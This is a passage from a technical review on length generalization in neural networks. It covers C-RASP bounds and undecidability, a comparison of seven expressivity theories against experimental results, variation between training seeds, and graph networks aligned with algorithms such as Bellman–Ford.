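The program checks that the x's come first and that y and Y alternate, with z's only before a y and Z's only before a Y. At each y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far must equal the number of x's, and at each Y the two running counts must be equal. So every block of z's is as long as the block of x's, and since there is one block of z's for each y, the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. One layer counts the letters and a second counts violations.

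For a whole equation, the program takes one such string for each step, separated by dollar signs, and checks that each variable has the same value throughout. It accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution. Therefore no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts anything, so equivalence is undecidable and there is no computable bound.

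The equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ shows how long the strings can get. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers, which Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues use, is 95,800, 217,519 and 414,560, with w = 422,481. A program for this equation needs only a few steps, even with a check that x, y and z are all at least 1, which rules out trivial solutions such as 0, 0 and 1 with w = 1. But any string the program accepts must contain at least 422,481⁴ copies of one letter, which is more than 3 × 10²². On all shorter strings, it gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything.

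The theorem also covers transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers outside attention but not inside it, because these transformers recognize the same languages as C-RASP programs.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) nevertheless gives a bound on the training length needed for some two-layer transformers. It assumes that the small network applied at each position is smooth, so a small change in its input can cause only a limited change in its output. For any long string, Izzo and colleagues construct a shorter one with nearly the same mix of symbols and local patterns, on which the transformer's output is nearly the same. Two transformers that agree on all the short strings must then nearly agree on long ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues think this is compatible with their theorem, because encoding an equation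 seems to require exact tests of whether two counts are equal, which smooth functions cannot provide. In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the error levelled off as the test strings grew beyond the training length. The final error was lower when the training strings were longer and higher when the task was more complex.

### A bound for fixed precision

Computers also round numbers inside attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a long enough string, each position's weight rounds to zero, so the head can effectively use only a limited number of positions. Transformers with this fixed precision correspond to a smaller version of C-RASP, which can add counts and compare the total with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. For example, this version can check whether a string has at least five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's.

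For this smaller language, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the length complexity is at most exponential in the size of the program. A condition such as "at least five a's" can be rewritten as "there is an a, with another a somewhere before it, another before that", and so on. If a formula built from such statements accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula. The rewriting can make the program exponentially longer, though, because a threshold of a million takes 20 binary digits to write but needs a million nested statements.

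Some programs really do need strings this long. Consider a one-line program that accepts a string of a's only if it contains exactly n of them. It differs from a program that rejects everything on a single string, which has n symbols. If n has ten binary digits, that string can have up to 1,023 symbols. With 20 digits the maximum is just over a million, and with 30 it is over a billion. (The T² bound for one-layer programs looks much smaller only because T is the size of the largest constant, and not the number of digits needed to write it.)

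### A few long strings or many short ones

All these bounds assume that the training data include every string up to some length. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) instead studies how many random examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program. The learner draws random weights until it finds a set that fits all the examples. The number of examples that suffices is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width of the network, divided by the acceptable error rate. The result covers only strings of the same lengths as those in training.

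*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) combines the number of strings and their length in one bound for fixed-precision transformers. When the trained transformer and a correct one run side by side on the same string, an automaton can track whether their outputs have ever differed. At fixed precision, this automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times, where C depends on the sizes of the two transformers, the alphabet and the precision. If some string leads to a disagreement, deleting every symbol that causes no change of state leaves a string of at most C symbols that leads to the same disagreement. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on all strings.

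A random string of C symbols is unlikely to go through all the changes. In the worst case only one of the s letters in the alphabet causes the next change, so the probability is 1 in s^C. Longer strings have more chances. With N random training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate at any greater length is, with high probability, at most

constant / (N · P(K))

where P(K) is the probability that an event with a 1-in-s chance happens at least C times in K tries. Suppose there are two letters and C is 20:

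| Training length K | Strings needed, compared with very long strings |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 times as many |
| 25 | 490 times as many |
| 30 | 20 times as many |
| 40 | 1.8 times as many |

Training strings shorter than 20 symbols give no guarantee, however many there are. Increasing the length from 20 to 40 symbols reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 600,000. Beyond 40 symbols, extra length helps very little. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, but Henry and colleagues also construct tasks in which the actual error depends on N and K in this way.

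Henry and colleagues tested the prediction with ordinary training on three kinds of task: detecting whether a string has at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, whether every letter of a k-letter alphabet has appeared, and which letters have previously followed the current one. The test strings were five times as long as the training strings. Larger values of k required both longer training strings and more of them, and using longer strings could greatly reduce the number needed. Network size mattered much less than the theory allows for. They used ten seeds but kept only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly, so the results don't show how often training achieves a perfect fit.

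### What the impossibility means for ordinary tasks

The uncomputability theorem rules out a single formula for the required length that covers every program of a given size. It doesn't imply that any particular task needs very long strings, just as x + 3 = 5 is easy to solve even though Matiyasevich's theorem rules out a general algorithm for Diophantine equations. For example, equivalence is decidable for regular languages. Transformers that Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained on at most 50 symbols usually stayed accurate well beyond that length on the regular languages that have a C-RASP program.

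The length needed also depends on which other rules the learner might choose. If the learner considers only automata with up to c states, examples of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to determine the rule. A two-layer transformer might instead learn a program that matches the right rule on inputs of up to 10²² symbols but departs from it on longer ones. A bias toward simple rules offers some protection, because a learner with this bias would not choose a complicated program when a simpler one fits the data. Only experiments can show whether gradient descent has a strong enough bias toward simple rules.

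Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest their results help explain why transformers in experiments always fail at some length, even when they generalize at first. This may be right for complicated rules, but it seems a poor explanation for majority. An ideal learner choosing among one-layer programs with equally small constants would need strings of only a few symbols to identify majority. If a transformer trained on strings of 50 symbols eventually gets majority wrong, the cause is more likely to be rounding or the training process than a lack of long examples.

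It is also unclear which theorem best describes real transformers. They run at fixed precision, so strictly speaking the exponential bound applies to them and the uncomputability theorem does not. Yet in theory fixed-precision transformers cannot recognize majority or brackets of limited depth at every length, while real ones handle both at lengths well beyond those they were trained on. Henry and colleagues ask whether some class of rules between those the two theorems cover has bounds short enough to use. Their own bound does not give a realistic figure, because C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the network's arithmetic can represent, which is around four billion for 32-bit numbers. The case for expecting a real model to answer correctly on longer strings therefore still depends on how well C-RASP has predicted experimental results.

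## How often have forecasts of length generalization come true?

Sarrof and colleagues call C-RASP an "empirically predictive framework" for length generalization. The 125-language test by Yang, Veseli and colleagues justified that description for regular languages. It is less clear how accurate such forecasts are on other tasks, or whether a cruder rule would predict just as well. Altabaa and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of seven theories helps answer both questions.

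### Seven theories against a constant guess

The comparison covers 19 tasks, including majority, parity, binary addition, balanced brackets, looking up an item in a list, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Each theory uses a simplified model of a transformer to classify the tasks as easy or hard.

For the length test, Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They trained 135 models for each task, five for each of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. They rescaled accuracy so that always giving the best single answer scored 0 and perfect performance scored 100 per cent. A model passed if it scored at least 90 per cent at every size up to 256. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, that score requires getting at least 95 per cent of answers right. A task counted as easy if at least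 one model passed.

Three look-up tasks drop out of the scoring. The theories' forecasts for them concern look-ups anywhere in the input, but the length test allowed look-ups only among the first 20 positions. For the other sixteen tasks, the forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Theory | A task is easy if | Forecasts right | "Easy" forecasts right | "Hard" forecasts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
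| C-RASP | a C-RASP program solves it | 13 of 16 | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Star-free | it is a star-free language | 10 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of simple logic gates solve it | 8 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | such circuits solve it with extra gates that can count | 8 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| MPC | many small computers solve it in a few rounds of messages | 8 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
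| BAPO | little information has to pass from the start of the input to the end | 8 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | changing one bit rarely changes the answer | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Always "hard" | (never) | 10 of 16 | none made | 10 of 16 |

Only C-RASP clearly beats the constant forecast. Star-free ties with the constant forecast, and four theories do worse. Sensitivity applies to only six of the tasks, and always answering "easy" would have been right on four of those. TC⁰ and MPC classify every task identically, so their scores amount to one test.

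C-RASP's lead of three over the constant forecast is fragile. The two forecasts differ only on the seven tasks that C-RASP classifies as easy, and C-RASP is right on five of them. Coin tosses would get at least five of the seven right 23 per cent of the time. One of the five also depends on a single training run, because only one of 135 models passed on brackets of one type with no depth limit. If that run had failed, C-RASP would have led by 12 to 11.

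However, the constant forecast does well here partly because of the choice of tasks. On the 17 regular languages that Huang and colleagues tested, it would have been right only four times, while C-RASP's larger version was right every time. Across both collections, which partly overlap, C-RASP is right on 30 of 33 tasks, compared with 19 for always answering "easy" and 14 for always answering "hard". The combined results are better evidence for C-RASP than either collection alone.

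### Misses and lucky hits

One of C-RASP's three wrong forecasts is for one-hop induction, where the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol after it. For `cadba`, the answer is `d`. No C-RASP program can do this for every string, but transformers passed the length test in 5 of the 27 configurations.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the way C-RASP models attention. Its programs can only average over earlier positions with equal weights, whereas a real attention head can compare a query with every key and select the match. They prove that to look up one of 2^m stored items, a single attention head needs a width roughly proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a size of at least the order of 2^m/m.

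For one-hop induction, though, recency seems to be the more important obstacle. The test used only four symbols, so a program could search for each one separately, but it would still have to find the latest occurrence, as in the flip-flop problem. The transformers that succeeded used relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between two positions and so can favour nearby ones.

The other two misses involve brackets with at most four open at once, one with a single type of bracket and one with two. Both have C-RASP programs, but no configuration passed. Huang and colleagues had found that transformers could handle brackets nested twelve deep, but their test strings were at most three times as long as the longest training strings, rather than eight times. The pass mark was also strict, because a single error made the whole string wrong, and in a string of 256 pairs the model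 had to list every legal next symbol at 513 points. If its errors were independent, a model would have to be right at about 99.98 per cent of these points to get 90 per cent of the strings right.

One model met this standard when the brackets had no depth limit, probably because a long random string without a limit spends most of its length well above depth zero, where the legal symbols stay the same and a rough count is enough. With a limit of four, the string is never more than two brackets away from a depth at which the legal symbols change. The failures don't contradict the C-RASP theorem, which guarantees success only beyond some unknown training length.

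The forecast for parity counts as correct, but probably for the wrong reason. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested models on inputs of the same size. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, the models got only 50 to 59 per cent right on a sample of their own training examples. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so the models could in principle have memorized the answers. This failure looks like a problem with optimization, and the absence of a program that works at every length can't explain it.

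Sensitivity is a better explanation. Flipping any single bit of a 256-bit string changes its parity, but on average only about 13 of the bits would change the majority if flipped individually. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a function is as sensitive to its input as parity is, a transformer that computes it is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. The correct solutions are therefore isolated and hard for gradient descent to find.

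Six of C-RASP's eight correct "hard" forecasts are also weak evidence that it can predict length generalization. These forecasts are for parity, two-hop and three-hop induction, and three graph tasks. Transformers struggled with all six tasks even when the training and test inputs were the same size, so length may not explain their failure on longer inputs. The proof for induction doesn't cover the experiments, because it requires at least five symbols for two hops and six for three, and the experiments used four.

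One of the graph tasks asks whether a given link appears in a list of links. Transformers failed to learn it when their only feedback was on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then moved the question to the start and gave feedback on every link, and one configuration passed the length test at size 256. The forecast of failure was therefore correct only for one way of presenting the task and training on it.

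### Why forecasts of failure did better

Across the whole table, 27 of the 34 "hard" forecasts were right (79 per cent), but only 33 of the 68 "easy" ones were (49 per cent). Part of this gap comes from the base rate. Assigning the same labels at random would have made about 61 per cent of the "hard" forecasts and 39 per cent of the "easy" ones right. Both kinds did better than chance, the "hard" ones by a wider margin.

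An "easy" forecast from C-RASP means only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. An "easy" forecast from TC⁰ or MPC is weaker. It means only that the theory has not ruled the task out, because these classes contain everything a transformer can do and also many tasks it cannot. Several unrelated problems can each make a "hard" forecast come true or an "easy" one fail, including a lack of suitable weights, a failure of training and a poor choice of position encoding.

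The grading favoured "easy" forecasts, which makes their record even less impressive. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 135 models passed. If each model independently had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.99^135, or 74 per cent. For the same reason, a failure by all 135 models is more informative than a pass by one.

However, each model was trained fairly briefly, on 8,192 different examples for 1,120 steps. On binary addition, accuracy at a fixed size improved with more data and varied widely between seeds, so the recorded failure may not be a permanent limit.

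### The effect of position encoding

None of the position encodings worked for every task. The relative encodings that worked for one-hop induction failed on brackets without a depth limit. Only a model with no position encoding and a special symbol marking the start of the input succeeded on that task. Sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed pattern of waves to the input, worked for looking up an item among the first 20 positions.

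None of the seven theories explains these differences, though C-RASP's separate versions for different encodings are a step towards explaining them. A forecast that a transformer can learn a task at longer lengths therefore does not specify which transformer can. For one-hop induction, a configuration picked at random from the 27 would have had a 19 per cent chance of being one that worked, and it would still have needed a good seed.

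Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention heads could only take equally weighted averages, as in C-RASP. These did much worse than the best ordinary transformers on many of the tasks. Ordinary transformers therefore seem to rely on abilities that C-RASP leaves out, even on some tasks where its forecasts are right.

### Pretrained models

Altabaa and colleagues gave most of the same tasks to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three worked examples of size 12. The test inputs ranged from size 8 to 128. They switched off reasoning, which lets a model write out intermediate steps, because the seven theories cover only a single pass through the network.

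The language models reliably solved only two of the 17 tasks at size 128: checking whether every bit is a 1 and whether a link appears in a list. The small transformers had failed to learn the link task with ordinary feedback, but they had learned majority and list look-up, which the language models failed at larger sizes.

No theory predicted these results well. C-RASP did best, with 12 of 17 right, but always answering "hard" would have got 15 right. The results suggest that a classification based on architecture alone is a poor guide to how a model with long and varied training will behave. They are not strictly a test of length generalization, since nobody outside the companies knows what lengths of similar tasks the models saw in training.

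Allowing GPT-5 a medium amount of reasoning changed most of the outcomes, and it solved most versions of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one task that combined three look-ups. The bracket failures probably reflect the answer format, which required a list of legal next symbols for every prefix of the string. On addition, between 3 and 25 per cent of the responses ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding these would not have changed the grade. The successes don't refute the theories, because in principle a transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can carry out any computation. But anyone forecasting how a deployed model will behave has to specify whether the model may reason first.

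### When identical setups give different results

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on 100-digit numbers. They wrote the digits in reverse order and labelled them to show which ones had the same place value. The best of ten runs scored over 98 per cent, a record at the time. All ten had almost no training error and perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The team then trained models from three sets of initial weights, each with five orderings of the training data. Changing the ordering could make a large difference even when the initial weights were the same, although some initial weights did well with any ordering.

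Zhao and colleagues ran their addition experiments 200 times at each model size, and the results varied between runs. They often formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes, so the average can be a result that hardly any run produces.

The two peaks help explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. As Zhao and colleagues increased the size of their models, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs that reached at least 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

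Zhao and colleagues checked whether the peaks came from the scoring, in which one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. The peaks remained when they used a continuous measure instead, the model's largest error on any single symbol of the answer. In a related experiment with larger language models, the distribution of loss on ordinary training data had only a single smooth peak. A forecaster therefore can't tell from good performance on familiar inputs which group a model belongs to.

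Some forecasts still hold for every seed. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer transformers were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all of them failed at twice those lengths, regardless of width. Adding layers made success possible, though about a quarter of the two-layer runs failed. Making four-layer networks wider first reduced their average accuracy and then increased it. The successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

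Failures can also be as systematic as successes. In another of their experiments, small language models learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, one that moves the main verb's auxiliary and one that moves the first auxiliary. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models trained on one mix of data, most followed the first rule on every test sentence, and some followed the second on every one. Nobody could say before training which rule a model would follow, but a forecaster who knew both rules could have worked out exactly which questions it would produce under each.

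Later studies confirm that seeds matter and suggest that training choices can change how much they matter. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 16-digit addition together with related tasks at length 32. The joint training helped the models add numbers of more than 16 digits, but results differed noticeably among five seeds, even though the training data were identical. Accuracy on the longer sums also fluctuated during training, so stopping at a different time could change the result.

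Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report their results as success rates, which makes them easier to use in a forecast. Their models had to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, but could often get the answer from whether the largest number was odd or even. The share of training examples on which this shortcut worked had opposite effects on two kinds of model:

| Shortcut works on | One layer, one head: runs that learned the true rule | Two layers, two heads: runs that learned the true rule |
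|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% of examples | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% of examples | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The larger model did best when the shortcut worked most often, which few people would have guessed. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model gets the shortcut examples right, those examples stop influencing its weights, and the remaining ones can push it towards the true rule. They counted a run as successful if it was ever perfect on examples where the shortcut fails, even if it later lost that ability. With a stronger weight decay setting, 21 of 30 runs of the larger model succeeded at the highest ratio, but 15 of those 21 later lost the ability.

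Changes in design can also reduce the variation between runs with little change in the average. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained small recurrent networks, which update a memory at each step, to keep a running total modulo 5. They used sequences of up to 40 symbols for training and 80 for testing. Over seven seeds, the basic network averaged 69 per cent with a standard deviation of 22 points, and a version with an extra attention component averaged 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 8. Seven seeds are too few to measure a spread precisely, but the difference is large, and someone relying on a single run would have good reason to prefer the second design.

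The variation between runs may be greatest for tasks near the limit of what a model can learn. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), a study of how generative models learn rules, repeated runs behaved almost identically on an easier version of a rule. Only one of three diffusion models learned a harder version, even with the largest training set shown. If this holds more widely, forecasters can be confident about very easy and very hard tasks but will often have to give odds for those in between.

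### What a forecast has to state

When some runs of the same setup succeed and others fail, "this architecture will generalize" is too vague to test. A better forecast would be that, of 30 runs with a specified setup, about 20 will score above 90 per cent at length 80 and the rest will score below 20 per cent. Specifying the setup means giving the task's format, the position encoding, the model size, the training data and when training stops. If the forecaster has a theory of how runs will fail, as in the question-forming experiment, the forecast can include it.

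Checking such a claim takes more than a few runs. If a setup succeeds 45 per cent of the time, all five runs in a set of five will fail about one time in twenty. Even the best result in the table above, 23 successes in 30 runs, is compatible with a true success rate from about 59 to 88 per cent.

For a single model, the forecast should be a probability. One way to score it is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so that lower scores are better. If 70 per cent of runs succeed, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and one who is always certain of success will average 0.30.

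None of the seven theories gives such probabilities. A proof that a task is impossible for a given kind of transformer justifies a forecast close to zero, if the proof covers the actual setup. A C-RASP program shows only that success is possible in principle. To estimate the success rate, researchers have to test other models trained in the same way. They can still predict the next model's behaviour in advance, because nobody has observed that model on longer inputs. But the prediction then rests mainly on experience with similar models, and the theory helps by identifying setups in which trying more seeds would be pointless.

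## Does a network built like an algorithm extrapolate like the algorithm?

C-RASP helps identify tasks that suit an existing architecture. Engineers can also start from the task and design a network whose parts match the steps of an algorithm that solves it. The algorithm is correct for inputs of every size, so one might hope the network will be too. Most research on this idea uses graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges, like towns connected by roads.

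### Message passing and the shortest path

A message-passing graph network keeps a vector for each node and updates all the vectors in rounds. In each round, a small neural network computes a message from each neighbour's vector and the data on the connecting edge. An aggregation step combines the messages, for example by taking their minimum, mean or sum, and a second small network uses the result to update the node's own vector. Every node uses the same two networks, so the same weights can be applied to a graph of any size. In k rounds, information can travel at most k edges.

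The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node, has a very similar form. In each round, every node v updates its distance d(v):

new d(v) = min [d(u) + length(u, v)], taken over v's neighbours u and v itself

The length from a node to itself is 0. The source starts at 0 and all other nodes start at infinity or, in a neural network, at a number larger than the sum of all edge lengths. For example, a graph might have four nodes, S, A, B and C, where S is the source. The edge S–A has length 4, S–B has 1, A–B has 2 and A–C has 3.

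| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The direct edge from S gives A a distance of 4 in round 1, but the route through B has a length of only 1 + 2 = 3. C first gets 7, based on A's old distance, and is corrected to 6 one round later.

Each operation has a counterpart in the network:

| Bellman–Ford | Graph network |
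|---|---|
| A node's current distance | The node's vector |
| Adding an edge length to a neighbour's distance | The small network that computes messages |
| Taking the minimum | The aggregation step, if the designer chooses the minimum |
| Storing the new distance | The small network that updates the vector |
| Repeating the step | Further rounds |

The network only has to learn to add two numbers and store the result. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network with n modules aligns with an algorithm if replacing the modules with some functions f₁, …, fₙ makes the network carry out the algorithm. The alignment is better when this number is smaller:

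n × (number of examples needed to learn the hardest of f₁, …, fₙ)

An ordinary network that takes the whole graph as one long input can also represent Bellman–Ford, but it would have to learn the entire loop.

Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment reduces the number of training examples a network needs. Their theorem covers only test inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't imply that the network will work on larger graphs. It also assumes that the modules are trained one after another with correct intermediate answers.

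A perfectly aligned network can still learn a wrong rule. Suppose no distance in the training graphs is greater than 20. The message module could learn to add the two numbers correctly up to 20 and to return 20 for any larger sum. The network would then fit the training data perfectly but give a distance of 20 for every node that is more than 20 away.

### A proof for shortest paths

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that the right training objective excludes such rules. They considered networks that aggregate by taking the minimum and learn to carry out K rounds of Bellman–Ford. The required training set is small. It consists almost entirely of paths with K + 1 edges, at most two of which have a length other than zero. The objective adds a penalty for complexity:

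loss = average error in the distances + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

The proof works by counting parameters:

1. A network with L layers, whose modules have m layers each, can carry out K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. With two rounds, two layers and two-layer modules, that makes ten.
2. A network with fewer non-zero parameters can't fit the training graphs closely. The lowest possible loss is therefore η × (mL + mK + K).
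3. Each extra non-zero parameter adds η to the loss. If a network's loss is within ε of the minimum, and ε is smaller than η, it has no extra parameters. This excludes the rule that stops at 20, because the network would need additional parameters to store the limit.
4. A network this sparse can do little more than multiply distances and edge lengths by constants, add them and take minimums. The training paths force the constants close to the values that reproduce Bellman–Ford.

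The conclusion is that for any graph with non-negative edge lengths, however large, each computed distance is between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct answer, where M is the number of nodes that count towards the training loss. If M is 50 and ε is 0.0001, the error is at most half a per cent. Anyone can calculate this bound in advance by comparing the loss on the small training graphs with the known minimum.

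The guarantee covers K rounds, which are enough only for shortest routes with at most K edges. Running the network repeatedly extends the guarantee to longer routes, but the errors can compound. In the worst case, an error of half a per cent grows to about 65 per cent after 100 repetitions. The theorem also does not establish whether training will find a network with a low enough loss.

In the experiments it did. Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. They trained a network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and found that its loss met the theorem's conditions. They then tested it on random graphs in which nodes had five neighbours on average, both for two rounds and for six rounds (by running it three times). The table gives the average relative error:

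| Test | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, with penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Two rounds, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Six rounds, with penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

Over two rounds, even the network trained without a penalty did no worse on larger graphs, so much of the extrapolation seems to come from the architecture. The penalty mattered more when errors could build up. It also mattered on a more varied test set, which included short cycles and graphs of up to 200 nodes with an edge between every pair. The error on that set was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. Testing only on sparse graphs would therefore have made the unpenalized network look far better than it was.

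### Which other algorithms can a network learn?

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the approach to other algorithms with a different argument. Suppose there is a measure of how much two graphs differ, and a finite set of training graphs such that every graph, of any size, is within r of at least one of them. Suppose also that the algorithm's answer changes by at most B times the difference between two graphs, and that a penalty in training holds the network to the same limit. Then

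error on any graph ≤ B·r + error on the nearest training graph + B·r

The first term limits how much the network's answer can change between the two graphs, and the last term limits how much the algorithm's answer can change. If B is 1 and both r and the training error are 0.01, the error can't exceed 0.03 on any graph.

This argument works for networks that aggregate by minimum, maximum or mean. It covers algorithms such as PageRank, which scores the importance of web pages from the links between them, and a fixed number of rounds of Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. PageRank suits the argument especially well because its error shrinks by a constant factor each round. With the common factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring every score within 0.01 of its final value, whatever the size of the graph. Bellman–Ford needs more rounds as the shortest paths get longer.

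In general, the theorem shows that a suitable training set exists but not how to construct it. For K rounds of Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues constructed one with only K + 1 paths, although the edge lengths and the weight of the penalty grow exponentially with K. In their tests, the error stayed at about 0.003 as the graphs grew from 64 to 1,024 nodes. A standard penalty on squared weights gave average errors of 0.013 to 0.037, with large differences between seeds. Neither their proof nor the earlier one guarantees that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss.

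If nothing in the input marks the source node, a standard graph network can't compute shortest distances, and its errors in their experiments were between 0.82 and 0.99. Their guarantee excludes networks that add up messages without normalizing the total, unless there is a limit on how many neighbours a node can have. Such a network can count neighbours, and no finite training set contains a close match for every possible count. These networks may still extrapolate, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

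In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) removed the approximation error. They trained the modules on the algorithm's individual instructions, written in binary, rather than on example graphs. Their network converts every output to 0 or 1 before passing it on, so small errors can't accumulate. They proved that the average of enough infinitely wide modules will execute Bellman–Ford and three other graph algorithms without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

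The guarantee holds only if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. All the algorithms except message flooding, which spreads a message through the graph, also need a unique number for each node. If the network stores these numbers in l bits, the graph can have at most 2^l − 1 nodes, or 1,023 for ten bits. The calculated ensemble sizes run into the thousands even for very small settings, so Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could train networks only for message flooding, mainly on trees with seven nodes. Their result is perhaps best understood as a guarantee that a network can learn to run a program somebody has already written.

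### Perfect scores on the CLRS benchmark

Researchers usually train these networks in less favourable conditions. The standard benchmark is CLRS, which contains 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. In the original version, models train on inputs of up to 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64 nodes.

Scores on the larger inputs have risen. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found that three early designs averaged between 45 and 60 per cent, and raised the average to 74 per cent on a merged list of 24 tasks. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, report 96.64 per cent across all 30. Their network keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) by combining (i, j) with (j, k) for every j, as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm does to compute shortest paths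 between all pairs. Closer alignment with this pattern may explain part of the improvement.

The relation between scores at the training size and scores on larger inputs matters more for forecasting, and Mahdavi and colleagues found it to be weak. When the task was to find nodes whose removal would split a graph, every architecture they tried was 100 per cent accurate at the training size, but accuracy on larger graphs ranged from 69 to 88 per cent. On another task, models with the same architecture all reached 99.5 per cent at the training size, but some scored around 60 per cent on larger inputs and others around 80. Accuracy on larger graphs could also keep changing after accuracy at the training size had stopped improving and was almost perfect. It rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 in this way while one model was learning to find bridges, which are edges whose removal would split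 the graph.

Even a high score on larger graphs can be misleading. The best model for finding bridges scored 98 per cent on the benchmark, where most bridges lay on chains hanging off the main body of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense clusters. In the first graph of each pair, the clusters were joined by a single edge, which was therefore a bridge. The second graph had another edge between the clusters, so the first edge was no longer a bridge. Guessing would get both graphs right for about 250 pairs, but the model did so for only seven. FloydNet's 96.64 per cent is also an average over particular test graphs, and it gives little indication of how the network would perform on graphs of a different shape.

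One failure was easier to foresee. CLRS labels nodes with evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A model that had mastered depth-first search on 16-node graphs failed when given only the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. This graph was the same size, but its labels all lay between 0 and 0.25, so comparing the two label ranges would have revealed the risk.

### Supervising the steps

CLRS also provides "hints", which record the state of the algorithm after each step, so a network can be trained to reproduce the steps as well as the final answer. All three designs that Mahdavi and colleagues compared did better without hints on most of the tasks, and Yu and colleagues found the same for FloydNet.

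Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, found a more effective use for hints. Many different inputs lead to the same next step. Bubble sort, for example, starts by swapping 2 and 1 whether the list is [2, 1, 3] or [2, 1, 5, 3]. Their method adds irrelevant items to training inputs and penalizes the network if its internal representation of the next step changes. Over 17 algorithms, this raised the average score on larger inputs from 79 to 93 per cent, and the score for heapsort from 32 to 95 per cent. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) improved the input encoder, which brought gains across many of the tasks. Neither method predicts which inputs a trained model will still get wrong.

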